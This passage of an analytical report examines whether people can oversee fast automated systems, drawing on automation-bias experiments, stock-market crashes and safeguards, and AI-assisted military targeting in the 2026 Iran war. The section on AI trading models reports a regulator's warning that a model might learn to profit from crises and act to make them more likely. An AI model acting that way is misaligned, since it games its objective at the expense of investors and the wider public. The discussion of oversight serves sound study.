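The program made the students worse at catching the mistakes it left, but they still responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the students without it.

Skitka then tested some remedies on 144 students, all of whom had the program. It made no difference to add a second crew member, to display the word "verify" with each instruction, or to tell the students that they must check. Teaching them about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they obeyed from 3.8 out of six to 2.6, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

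In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots who flew aircraft with computerised cockpits. Making these pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, though careful pilots may be more likely to feel that way. Pilots also tended to "remember" seeing expected readings that had never appeared. An organisation therefore can't find out whether its reviewers checked something just by asking them.

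### Taking back the wheel

Lack of time is a much bigger part of the problem for drivers. In the studies that Wagner collected, they needed up to 40 seconds to regain adequate control of an automated car. Cars have improved since those studies, but much of the delay comes from the driver, who has to look up, work out what is happening and choose what to do. Better software can help mainly by giving an earlier warning. A car can alert the driver in good time if it is due to leave the motorway in two minutes, but it may give no warning if it has failed to recognise a lorry across the road. Wagner adds that drivers find such failures hard to predict, because automated cars tend to misidentify objects, whereas people tend to lose concentration. Ordinary owners also lack the handover training that professional test drivers receive.

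Boredom makes the shortage of time worse. Bainbridge wrote in 1983 that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching for a rare event for more than about half an hour. A driver who has stopped paying attention needs longer to take over. Even an attentive driver may be too late in an emergency that leaves two or three seconds, and in that case step 2 of the argument is true.

### Ten seconds or twenty-five

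An office reviewer usually has the facts on the screen and only has to judge them. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked 47 people to predict whether school students had passed or failed a course, using ten facts about each student, such as weekly study time. Next to the facts, participants saw a prediction from an AI that they had been told was 85% accurate. In eight of the 36 cases, the experimenters had secretly reversed a correct prediction.

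People rejected 48% of these false predictions when they had 10 seconds per case and 67% when they had 25 seconds. They rejected only about a tenth of the AI's other predictions with either time limit, so the extra time made them better at spotting false predictions, not just more likely to disagree with the AI. The study was small, and the effect was only just statistically significant.

People still accepted a third of the false predictions when they had 25 seconds, which a pilot study had suggested was enough for the task. Reviewers have reportedly denied insurance claims in 1.2 seconds and approved military targets in 20 seconds, though these judgements are far harder.

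In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues had 316 people solve logic puzzles for 20 minutes. In each puzzle, people applied a list of rules to choose the best medicine for a sick alien, and they earned half a point for a medicine that worked less well. Half the participants saw timers, including one with a recommended limit of 60 seconds per alien. An AI suggested the best medicine 60% of the time, one that worked less well 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some people saw its advice immediately, while others had to answer first and could then change their minds.

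| Help from the AI | Score, no timers | Score, timers | Poor advice followed, no timers | Poor advice followed, timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 51% | – | – |
| Advice shown first | 77% | 74% | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 79% | 76% | 36% | 44% |

When people saw the AI's advice first, time pressure made them much more likely to follow poor advice. Yet it lowered their scores by only 3 points, compared with 15 points for people who had no AI. Defenders of speed can fairly say that following the AI was a sensible way to save time, because its advice was usually good.

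The people who followed the most bad advice in the first ten minutes generally also followed the most in the next ten. Swaroop and colleagues used the first half of the session to identify the people who relied on bad advice least, then measured their scores in the second half. Under time pressure, this group scored higher than both the AI alone and people working without it. So some people can improve on a machine's answer in under a minute, at least when the puzzle is small and all the information is on the screen.

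In a separate experiment with 159 people, each person alternated between working with and without timers, and time pressure had no significant effect on how much bad advice they followed. After one block with timers, people kept working fast without them. The same might happen in an office, where giving reviewers more time may not be enough to make them careful again if managers have rushed them for years.

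### More time with the answer on the screen

Rastogi and colleagues also ran a larger experiment, with 479 people, that separates the effect of time from that of the advice. This time participants had three useful facts that the AI lacked, which gave them a real chance of correcting it.

The most informative cases are those in which the AI was wrong and had low confidence in its prediction. People who worked without the AI got 61.8% of these right, while another group that saw its prediction got only 37.5% right. Both groups had the same facts and 25 seconds per case, so the difference of 24 percentage points came from seeing the wrong answer.

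Psychologists call this anchoring. People start from an answer they have seen and don't move far enough away from it. Telling a third group whether the AI's confidence was high or low helped a little. That group got 43.8% of these cases right, still far below people who never saw the prediction.

Less time did not always make people defer more to the AI. The group that had only 10 seconds for the AI's high-confidence predictions agreed with 84% of them, while people who had 17.5 seconds for every prediction agreed with 88%. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that the first group had come to distrust the AI, because they got more time only when it was likely to be wrong.

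Across all cases, every group of people was right about 61% or 62% of the time, and the AI alone was right 60% of the time. The advice helped people in some cases and misled them in others, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

For the benefits office, this suggests that a recommendation already in the file may harm a review as much as a short deadline does. Officials could read the file and record a provisional view before they see the program's recommendation. This would take longer, but they would spend the extra time forming an independent judgement.

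### Making people wait

Another way to get people to think first is to delay the algorithm's prediction. Park and colleagues tried this in 2019 by making people deliberate before the prediction appeared. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites earlier work showing that a slow algorithm can improve users' accuracy, and reports a test of a similar delay.

In one experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI made suggestions and was right about 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. The other designs forced people to think first by making them click a button to see the suggestion, give their own answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds with a message on screen that the AI was processing the image.

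When the AI picked out the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time in the ordinary designs and 48% of the time in those that forced them to think. The button, the prior answer and the wait did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that a delay works better than the other two.

People without any AI found the right ingredient in 49% of the cases that the AI got wrong. This fell to 8% when people saw the AI's suggestion at once, and forcing them to think raised it only to 27%.

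Forced thinking also failed to improve the overall result. People found the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% of the time without it. A formula shows why:

overall accuracy = 0.75 × accuracy when the AI is right + 0.25 × accuracy when the AI is wrong

When people had to think first, their accuracy on cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong rose from 8% to 27%. Overall accuracy stayed almost the same, so their accuracy where the suggestion was right must have fallen from about 72% to 67%, because they turned down more good suggestions too. Making people think first could still be worthwhile if the AI's mistakes did more harm than the reviewers' own.

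The benefit was also uneven. Buçinca and colleagues divided people by how much they said they enjoyed effortful thinking. Among those who enjoyed it more, designs that forced them to think reduced the share of wrong suggestions they followed from 77% to 57%. Among the others, the share fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that was not statistically significant. The people who gained most liked the forced designs less than the ordinary ones. In general, when the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so an organisation that chooses software based on what its staff prefer may end up with worse review.

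The AI in these experiments was either simulated or a simple statistical model. People may find it harder to doubt a current language model, which can give fluent reasons for a wrong answer. Researchers have started to study forced thinking with newer AI tools, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) applies it to AI-assisted writing.

### When the machine is usually right

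A reviewer may also defer to a program because it is more accurate. Suppose the program makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 98% right, while a reviewer who judges the same cases independently gets 90% right. They will disagree on 116 cases, and the program will be right in 98 of them and the reviewer in 18. If the reviewer overrides the program every time they disagree, the number of mistakes rises from 20 to 100.

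More time helps if it makes the reviewer more accurate than the program. With 99% accuracy, the reviewer would be right in about 20 of 30 disagreements, and overriding the program in all 30 would cut the mistakes from 20 to 10. But if the extra time raises the reviewer's accuracy only from 90% to 95%, the program will still be right in most disagreements. The reviewer would then need some way to tell which disagreements are worth pursuing, such as a document that wasn't given to the program.

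Some researchers call this difficulty the control problem. People supervise a machine worst when it is reliable enough that they stop checking but not reliable enough to be left alone. Someone who approves an AI agent's requests all day, nearly all of them harmless, is in that position. People notice more failures when a machine fails often, but few organisations would buy a worse program to keep their staff alert. A more practical answer is to divide the task, so that the program alone handles the parts it does almost perfectly and people decide the rest themselves.

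### Officials who are free to disagree

Laws on government algorithms often rely on a person to catch the machine's mistakes. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green compared these policies with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require.

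Some of the evidence comes from people using algorithms on the job. Police in London who used live face recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. US judges, by contrast, often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Green also reports that explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more.

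The judges' behaviour is poor evidence for step 2, because they could change the decision in time and did. They had control but, on this evidence, used it badly. That is a good reason to doubt that human review makes decisions fairer or more accurate, but whether people can exercise control at all is a separate question. In a more encouraging case from Green's review, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by a program that scored reports of neglect and abuse.

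Before agencies adopt an algorithm, Green wants them to show that it is suitable and that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the evidence, and agencies could use the algorithm only with democratic approval. If officials trust an algorithm so little that they expect staff to override it constantly, Green thinks they should improve it or stop using it.

### Is the reviewer really involved?

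Time is only one of Wagner's seven criteria for telling real human involvement from rubber-stamping. Reviewers also need suitable qualifications, enough support, all the relevant information, the authority to change the decision, and a system that fits the way they work. The remaining criterion is legal liability. If a reviewer would bear most of the liability for a failure, the organisation may have put them there to take the blame.

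Wagner's example of police searches at borders shows why authority matters. A program uses passenger records to suggest whom to search. Officers can in theory ignore its suggestions, but Wagner thinks they are very unlikely to do so, partly because the police use each search to test the program. An officer with an hour to consider a suggestion would probably still carry out the search.

Social media moderators fail several of the criteria. They often have only a few seconds per post, they are badly paid and rarely have legal training, and another algorithm checks their decisions for consistency. In *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, Clyde (2021) argues that such reviewers have responsibility without power, and that a company with enough staff to review every decision properly would not need the automation. The claim about staffing goes too far, because a program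 can still save time by gathering and sorting the evidence for the person who decides.

Wagner also says that reviewers should disagree with the machine regularly. This test can mislead when the machine is accurate. If a program is wrong in 2% of cases, a perfect reviewer would change only one decision in 50, and a reviewer who changed five would be adding mistakes.

The benefits office could learn more by planting errors. Each month, it could slip 100 files with known mistakes into the reviewers' normal work and remove those files before anyone receives a letter. If reviewers catch 10 of the mistakes in 43 seconds per file and 60 in ten minutes, they mainly need more time. If they catch only 15 even with ten minutes, the office could hide the program's recommendation until they have recorded their own view, and see whether they catch more. If they report 60 but their managers let them change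 only 20, the office should give them more authority before giving them more time.

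## Can a race for speed be slowed? The evidence from stock markets

A benefits office could give its reviewers ten minutes per file instead of 43 seconds without losing applicants to a faster office, but a trading firm that waited ten minutes before each trade would soon have no business. Share trading became too fast for human reactions about two decades ago, so it can help show whether the benefits of automation depend on speed, as stated in step 1 of the argument, and whether anyone can restrain speed once rivals compete on it.

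High-frequency trading uses programs to buy and sell within fractions of a second, for a tiny profit on each of a great many trades. Chesterman (2020), in *Move Fast and Break Things*, reports estimates that it makes up around half of trading volume in the US and Europe. He also mentions a Chicago company that spent $300 million on a cable to New Jersey to save three milliseconds.

### Why both firms buy speed

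Suppose two firms compete for a prize of 10. The faster firm wins it, and if they are equally fast, each gets half on average. Becoming fast costs 3.

| | B stays slow | B buys speed |
|---|---|---|
| A stays slow | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 7 |
| A buys speed | A gets 7, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B stays slow, A gets 7 by buying speed and 5 by staying slow. If B buys speed, A gets 2 by buying it too and 0 by staying slow. A therefore does better by buying speed whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both spend 3 on equipment, neither gets ahead, and they end up with 2 each instead of the 5 each they would have had if both had stayed slow.

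The firms could promise each other to stay slow, but either would gain 2 by breaking the promise, so somebody else would have to change the payoffs to stop the race. In this example, speed is worth buying only if it costs less than half the prize. If a rule cut the prize from 10 to 5, a firm that bought speed alone would make 2, less than the 2.5 it would make by staying slow, and the race would stop.

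The example assumes that speed benefits no one else. If it also made trading cheaper for investors, the 6 might be worth spending.

### What the race costs

Most exchanges process orders continuously and one at a time. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, argue that this design causes the race. Suppose a dealer is offering a share at £10.00 when public news raises its value to £10.02. The dealer tries to withdraw the offer while nine other firms try to take it. Even if all ten are equally fast, the exchange must process one message first, and nine times out of ten that message will come from another firm. Dealers recover these losses from investors by widening the spread, the gap between their buying and selling prices.

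Budish and colleagues studied one such opportunity, which arises when the price of a future on the S&P 500 index moves in Chicago before the price of a fund that tracks the same index moves in New York. They estimated that it was worth about $75 million a year. As firms became much faster between 2005 and 2011, the typical opportunity went from lasting 97 milliseconds to lasting 7, but the profit on each one hardly changed, as in the example.

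The London study by Aquilina and colleagues measured the cost more broadly. Ordinary market data leave out the losers of a race, because a failed order changes nothing on the exchange. The researchers obtained all 2.2 billion messages that passed between traders and the London Stock Exchange over nine weeks in 2015, including failed orders. A typical FTSE 100 share had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner's median lead over the first loser was 46 microseconds, while a person needs roughly 200,000 microseconds to react. In about 4% of races, small random delays in the exchange's computers gave the win to a message that had arrived later.

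All the races in one share took up 0.043 seconds of the trading day but accounted for about 22% of trading volume. Six firms won 82% of them. The average race was worth about £2, which adds up to about £60 million a year in the UK and, by extrapolation, about $5 billion in share markets worldwide. The global figure is rough, and other definitions of a race gave estimates from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

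The races act like a tax on investors of about 50p on a £10,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues say that ordinary households saving for retirement need not worry about it. For a pension fund that trades billions, it is a real expense. The researchers estimate that ending the races would cut the cost of trading, as measured by the spread, by 17%.

### What automation gave investors

Defenders of fast trading point out that spreads were much wider when people did the work. The best evidence comes from a 2003 change at the New York Stock Exchange. Until then, a specialist had to update the published price of each share by hand. The exchange switched to automatic updates for a few shares at a time, so researchers could compare shares that had switched with shares that hadn't. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011), in *Does algorithmic trading improve liquidity*, found that the change increased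 algorithmic trading and narrowed spreads, particularly for large companies. Dealers also lost less to better-informed traders.

*Harmonized circuit breakers* (Subrahmanyam, 2012), a review for the UK government, found that most studies of high-frequency trading reported benefits, though some linked it to overreaction and slightly larger price swings. *Moore's Law versus Murphy's Law* (Kirilenko and Lo, 2013) also credits algorithms with "tremendous cost savings", but adds that whatever can go wrong will go wrong "faster and bigger when computers are involved".

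These benefits don't justify the race for microseconds. Aquilina and colleagues note that most of the fall in trading costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, when firms were replacing people with programs. Much of the race to make those programs even faster came later. Step 1 is therefore true of markets only in a limited sense. Investors gained a lot when programs began trading faster than people could, and probably very little when reaction times fell from 50 microseconds to 40.

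### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US shares were already falling because of worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, a type of futures contract on the S&P 500. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the fund set its program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

This instruction was dangerous because volume can rise without any new buyers. If traders exchanged 20,000 contracts in one minute, the program would sell 1,800 in the next. If fast traders then passed those contracts back and forth until volume reached 100,000 a minute, the program would sell 9,000.

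High-frequency traders bought the contracts for about nine minutes. At around 2:41 they started selling aggressively, and as volume rose, the fund's program sold faster. By 2:45 the high-frequency traders were mainly trading with one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts, nearly half of the total volume in that period.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange CME paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure then eased, buyers came back and the price began to recover. The fund's program kept selling as the market rose, until 2:51.

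The pause did not cover individual shares, and some kept falling. At one point shares in the consulting company Accenture, normally worth about $40, traded at one cent. Most prices had returned to their earlier levels by three o'clock. The exchanges then cancelled trades at prices more than 60% away from those at 2:40, so an investor who had sold at a 55% loss got nothing back.

The US already had a circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading after a large price move, but it applied to the whole market and required a fall of at least 10%. After 2:30, a 10% fall no longer triggered a halt, and the fund started selling at 2:32.

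CME Group (2010) attributes the recovery to its five-second pause, which it says gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. CME is not a neutral judge of its own safeguard, and buyers might have returned anyway once prices were so low. But the timing fits CME's explanation, and the fund was still selling when prices recovered, so an end to its selling can't have caused the recovery.

CME's market paused automatically at 2:45:28, under a rule whose trigger and pause length people had chosen beforehand. This was advance control, and it worked faster than any supervisor could have.

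The official report said the fund's sale had set off the crash. In 2015 US prosecutors also charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with contributing to it. Sarao had used a program to place about $200 million of orders and cancel them before anyone could accept them, which pushed prices down. He later pleaded guilty to manipulating the market. Chesterman concludes that the algorithms could hardly be blamed, since Sarao's software had done what he asked. That may be right about blame, but Wiener worried about fast machines carrying out careless instructions, and the fund's instruction to "sell regardless of price" is a good example.

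### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, the SEC, describes how Knight lost over $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012.

- **From 27 July.** Knight installs new software on the eight servers that send its orders to exchanges. A technician misses one server, and nobody checks. That server still has a function that Knight stopped using in 2003, and the new software happens to use the same signal that once switched the old function on.
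- **8:01 a.m.** An internal system starts sending staff e-mails that mention an error with the old function. It sends 97 before trading begins. Staff don't generally read these messages, and nobody acts on them.
- **9:30.** The market opens. The eighth server receives customers' orders and sends them out again and again, because in 2005 Knight moved the code that counted how many shares it had already bought or sold.
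- **Soon after the opening.** Senior staff see a huge position building up in one account, but can't tell where it is coming from. Technicians look for the fault while the system keeps trading.
- **During the search.** The technicians remove the new software from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers now run the old function too.
- **About 10:15.** Knight stops the orders. From 212 customer orders, it has made 4 million trades in 154 shares, almost 1,500 trades a second.

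Knight now held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost the money getting out of these positions, and merged with another firm the following year.

A person could not have reviewed 1,500 trades a second, so step 2 was true of each trade. But people had 89 minutes to read the e-mails and another 45 to disconnect the system. They noticed the problem quickly but spent most of the remaining time trying to understand it. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. A rule to stop first and investigate afterwards would have removed "time to understand" from the sum in the timing condition.

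An automatic limit would have been better still. The account in which the shares piled up had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block orders. If the position grew at a steady rate, it passed $2 million in less than a second. Knight knew how to build such a limit, because one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they lost too much.

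A US rule already required brokers to have controls that blocked orders above a preset threshold. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, and the SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under that rule.

### Halts and price bands

A month after the Flash Crash, the SEC approved a circuit breaker for individual shares. Exchanges had to stop trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

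Price bands replaced this rule from 2013. For shares in most large companies, exchanges may not carry out trades more than 5% above or below the average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. With a band in place, a share that had been trading at $40 could not suddenly have sold for one cent, because the exchange would have refused any trade below $38.

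Price bands can also disrupt trading. When US shares opened sharply lower on 24 August 2015, the bands triggered 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds. Dealers found it hard to value a fund while some of the shares it held were not trading, and several funds traded far below the value of their holdings. The exchanges later changed how trading restarts after a halt.

Halts of the whole market are so rare that it is harder to tell whether they help. When Subrahmanyam reviewed the evidence in 2012, the US had had only one, in 1997, and traders had left fewer orders on the exchange the next day. In Tel Aviv, a closure during the crash of 1987 smoothed price movements but did not change how far prices eventually fell. In Tokyo, prices swung more in the days after a share hit its daily limit. Subrahmanyam made only a cautious case for circuit breakers, mainly as protection against extreme imbalances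 and mistaken orders.

The prospect of a trading halt can even speed up the selling that the halt is meant to stop. Suppose trading ends for the day if the market falls 7%, and it is already down 6%. An investor who needs cash by the evening and would otherwise have waited now has a reason to sell immediately. Economists call this the magnet effect. Subrahmanyam cites a laboratory experiment in which people traded faster as the price approached the level that would stop trading.

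China seems to have had a severe case of this in January 2016, when it introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January the market fell 5%, paused, reopened and reached 7% within a couple of minutes, ending the trading day within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the rule that night. The rule wasn't the only cause, since investors were also worried about China's currency, but having the two thresholds so close together gave them a strong reason to sell before the market closed.

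The US experience with trading halts has been better. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, trading stopped for 15 minutes on each of four days after the S&P 500 fell 7%. The index never fell far enough on those days to trigger the next halt, at 13%. A working group of exchanges and financial firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market and done no harm, though the exchanges were partly judging their own rules.

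Subrahmanyam adds that the magnet effect depends on people seeing the halt coming. When a faulty program moves prices without warning, they have no time to rush to trade before the halt. Halts may therefore work better for accidents like the Flash Crash than for the human panics that regulators designed them to address after the crash of 1987.

### Delays and auctions

Circuit breakers limit the damage when something goes wrong, but they don't slow the race for speed on an ordinary day. Slowing it would require reducing the reward for being first.

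IEX, a US exchange, runs incoming orders through a long coil of cable that delays them by 350 microseconds. The delay protects investors who ask IEX to keep their orders in line with the market price. IEX's own computer receives prices from other exchanges without this delay, so it can update those investors' orders before a faster trader reaches them. An ordinary order at a fixed price doesn't get this protection. The delay by itself doesn't change which trader comes first, because it is the same for everyone.

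In 2018, Edwin Hu, an economist at the SEC, studied data from IEX's change from a private trading venue to a full exchange. He found none of the harm to the wider market that opponents had warned a deliberate delay would cause.

Budish and colleagues propose a more thorough change, in which exchanges collect orders and match them all at once in an auction, for example every 100 milliseconds. Suppose one firm gets news 0.1 milliseconds before its rival. If the news breaks 40 milliseconds into the interval, both firms have time to send their orders before the auction, so the lead is worthless. The lead matters only if the news comes so late that the faster firm makes the auction and the slower one misses it. That window lasts 0.1 milliseconds, or 0.1% of the interval. In the payoff example, the prize for speed would shrink from 10 to about 0.01, so paying 3 for it would no longer be worthwhile.

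Firms that arrive in time have to compete on price. If several of them know that a share on offer at £10.00 is worth £10.02, they will bid the price up to nearly £10.02, so the dealer no longer loses the difference. In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish and colleagues argued that auctions would also make small flash crashes less likely, because more orders would be waiting at each price.

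The 17% saving on trading costs is an estimate from the London data, and no large exchange has tested it by switching entirely from continuous trading to such auctions. In 2020, Taiwan's exchange switched from auctions held every few seconds to continuous trading. Aquilina and colleagues point out that the firms that profit from the race have a strong incentive to preserve it. An exchange that switched to auctions alone would also risk losing those firms' business to its competitors, so exchanges face a version of the same payoff table.

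Auctions would stop firms from wasting money on speed. But even if every exchange adopted them, people couldn't review trades one by one, since 100 milliseconds is less than human reaction time. Keeping a program like Knight's under control would still require limits on what it can buy and a way to shut it down.

### Would slowing down work elsewhere?

Chesterman (2021), in *Speed*, says that circuit breakers, which pause trading, will not solve all the problems that fast AI systems raise. They were introduced after the 1987 crash to give frightened people time to think rationally, and he observes that a lack of rationality is not generally the problem with trading programs. He accepts that artificial delays may be the only way to keep using rules designed for people, but thinks they could destroy much of what makes fast systems valuable. He also calls slowing down "unsustainable", because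 computers will keep getting faster, and expects regulators to need new institutions and AI systems of their own.

Chesterman is right that a pause helps with only some kinds of harm. In another of his examples, online shops use programs that instantly match each other's prices. No shop then gains customers by cutting its price, so prices may stay high even if no one has agreed to fix them. A five-minute halt would not prevent this, although he mentions a proposal to make shops wait before changing a price.

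His claim that slowing down is unsustainable is less convincing for stock markets. An exchange that holds an auction every 100 milliseconds can keep that interval even if traders buy computers that are ten times faster. Every order on an exchange also passes through one operator, which can delay it, refuse it or stop trading altogether. That condition is harder to meet elsewhere, since rival armies and rival AI developers have no such operator between them.

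Regulators are now considering what happens when trading programs learn their own strategies. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that many firms might rely on similar AI models and could then all sell at the same time. It also warned that a model could learn that it makes more money in a crisis and act to make one more likely. A report on AI in capital markets published the same year by IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, covered similar risks, including firms' dependence on a few suppliers.

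Price bands and position limits apply to such a model as they do to older software, because they restrict its trades regardless of how it chooses them. They are less useful if a hundred firms' models all sell at once while each stays within its own limits. A regulator would have to compare models across firms to spot that in advance, since no single firm can see what the others' programs are about to do.

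## Does faster targeting leave room for judgement in war?

A stock exchange can slow all its traders at once, but nobody can do that to two opposing armies, so each has to decide how fast to fight without knowing whether the other will slow down too. How much they can slow down depends on the decision. A ship's crew has only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, while commanders planning to bomb a naval base can choose the day, because the base will probably still be there a week later.

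### Defence against missiles

Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that many navies use as a ship's last defence, is effective to about 1.5 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers that distance in five seconds, and a supersonic one at 700 metres a second covers it in about two. If an officer had to identify each missile and order the gun to fire, the order would usually come too late.

The crew therefore decide beforehand whether the gun may fire automatically and in which directions. The gun's computer then checks whether an object is approaching, could still hit the ship, and is moving at a speed between a minimum and a maximum. If all three are true, the gun opens fire, and the crew can only intervene to stop it.

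Advance control suits this setting because few harmless objects fly straight at a warship at that speed. Still, the criteria sometimes fit the wrong object. In the 1991 Gulf War, a Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released to confuse an Iraqi missile, and several rounds hit the Missouri. In 1996, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down a US aircraft towing its practice target, but both crew members survived.

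Patriot, a land-based system, shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles at much longer range, so its crew may have a minute to decide. Before an attack, they enter the areas to defend and the codes friendly aircraft use to identify themselves. They also choose whether a person has to approve each launch or the computer fires unless someone stops it.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary, the computer had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. Its criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world. The Tornado's identification equipment wasn't working, and much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US. The Patriot crew had about a minute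 to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the summary says, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

Ten days later, a Patriot killed Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, who had worked on the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, writes that the radar had shown a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer told the battery to get its launchers ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

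A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot crews' procedures were largely automatic and that their training had taught them to trust the software. That would suit a heavy missile attack, but Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles in the war, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. The two mistakes were few relative to the number of flights, but they accounted for two of the 11 targets that Patriots engaged. The task force wanted operators to have more control. A crew with one minute to act could do little about overly broad criteria, which the people who wrote them had years to refine.

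### Iran Air Flight 655

People under time pressure also make terrible mistakes when they make the decisions themselves. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed a fighter was diving towards them, but the ship's computer records later showed that the aircraft had been climbing and sending a civilian identification signal.

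The US Navy's inquiry found that about 3 minutes and 40 seconds passed between the captain learning that the aircraft might be a threat and the decision to fire. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the inquiry thought stress had led the crew to fit the data to the attack they expected. O'Connor notes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), a Newsweek analysis, that investigators blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel and that little or no AI was involved.

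The Vincennes case is strong evidence against assuming that a person's decision is the safe one. A program that compared successive readings of the aircraft's altitude might have warned the crew of their mistake. But some of the time pressure came from earlier human choices. A 1992 Newsweek investigation reported that the Vincennes had pursued gunboats into Iranian waters, which put the ship near the airliner's route.

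### A thousand targets in a day

The US and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026, opening mostly with planned strikes. Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force officer, writes in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* that US forces reportedly struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and over 13,000 in 38 days.

They used the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by the company Palantir. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that the system combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. The system also identified the unit best placed to attack each target and suggested weapons and directions of attack. The language model Claude scanned and summarised documents. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), said that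 AI had shortened processes from hours or days to seconds.

A military that strikes a thousand targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds, can spend much longer than that reviewing each one, because many people can review different targets at once and can start long before the war. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the US had compiled its list of fixed targets over decades, that military lawyers scrutinise it, and that reviewers normally look at targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If 200 reviewers each spent ten hours on the list in those two days, each of 1,000 targets would get two hours of review. The same strike rate is also possible with two minutes of review per target, so the rate alone doesn't show how long each review took.

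Reviewers have less time when a target appears during the war, such as a missile launcher on a lorry. Steven Feldstein, a former US official at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that the time for reviewing intelligence is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that critics gave a similar warning at a hearing in Washington.

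AI also sped up warnings to aircrews. Michael Conley, the general in charge of Air Force special operations, said that threat intelligence now reached the cockpit in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. An aircraft flying at 480 kilometres an hour covers 160 kilometres in 20 minutes and 400 metres in three seconds. Crews could previously fly over a threat before the warning arrived, but now they have time to think about how to avoid it. This is a very good case for speed, because the crew get information faster and still decide what to do.

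### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a London-based group that records civilian casualties, identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. The local prosecutor gave a final toll of 156, after earlier Iranian reports of 168.

The school stood beside a base of the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's armed forces, and had once belonged to it. Satellite images show that a fence separated the two by 2016. The evidence that the US carried out the strike is strong, though President Trump said, "I don't think it was us." Just Security reports that video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base on the same day, that experts found fragments consistent with the same weapon, and that no other country in the war is known to use it.

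There is still no official public account of the cause. A general from outside CENTCOM investigated, and members of Congress say the general submitted a first version of the report in April. CENTCOM has held it since, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. The Pentagon had not released the findings by 26 November, when Newsweek published O'Connor's analysis.

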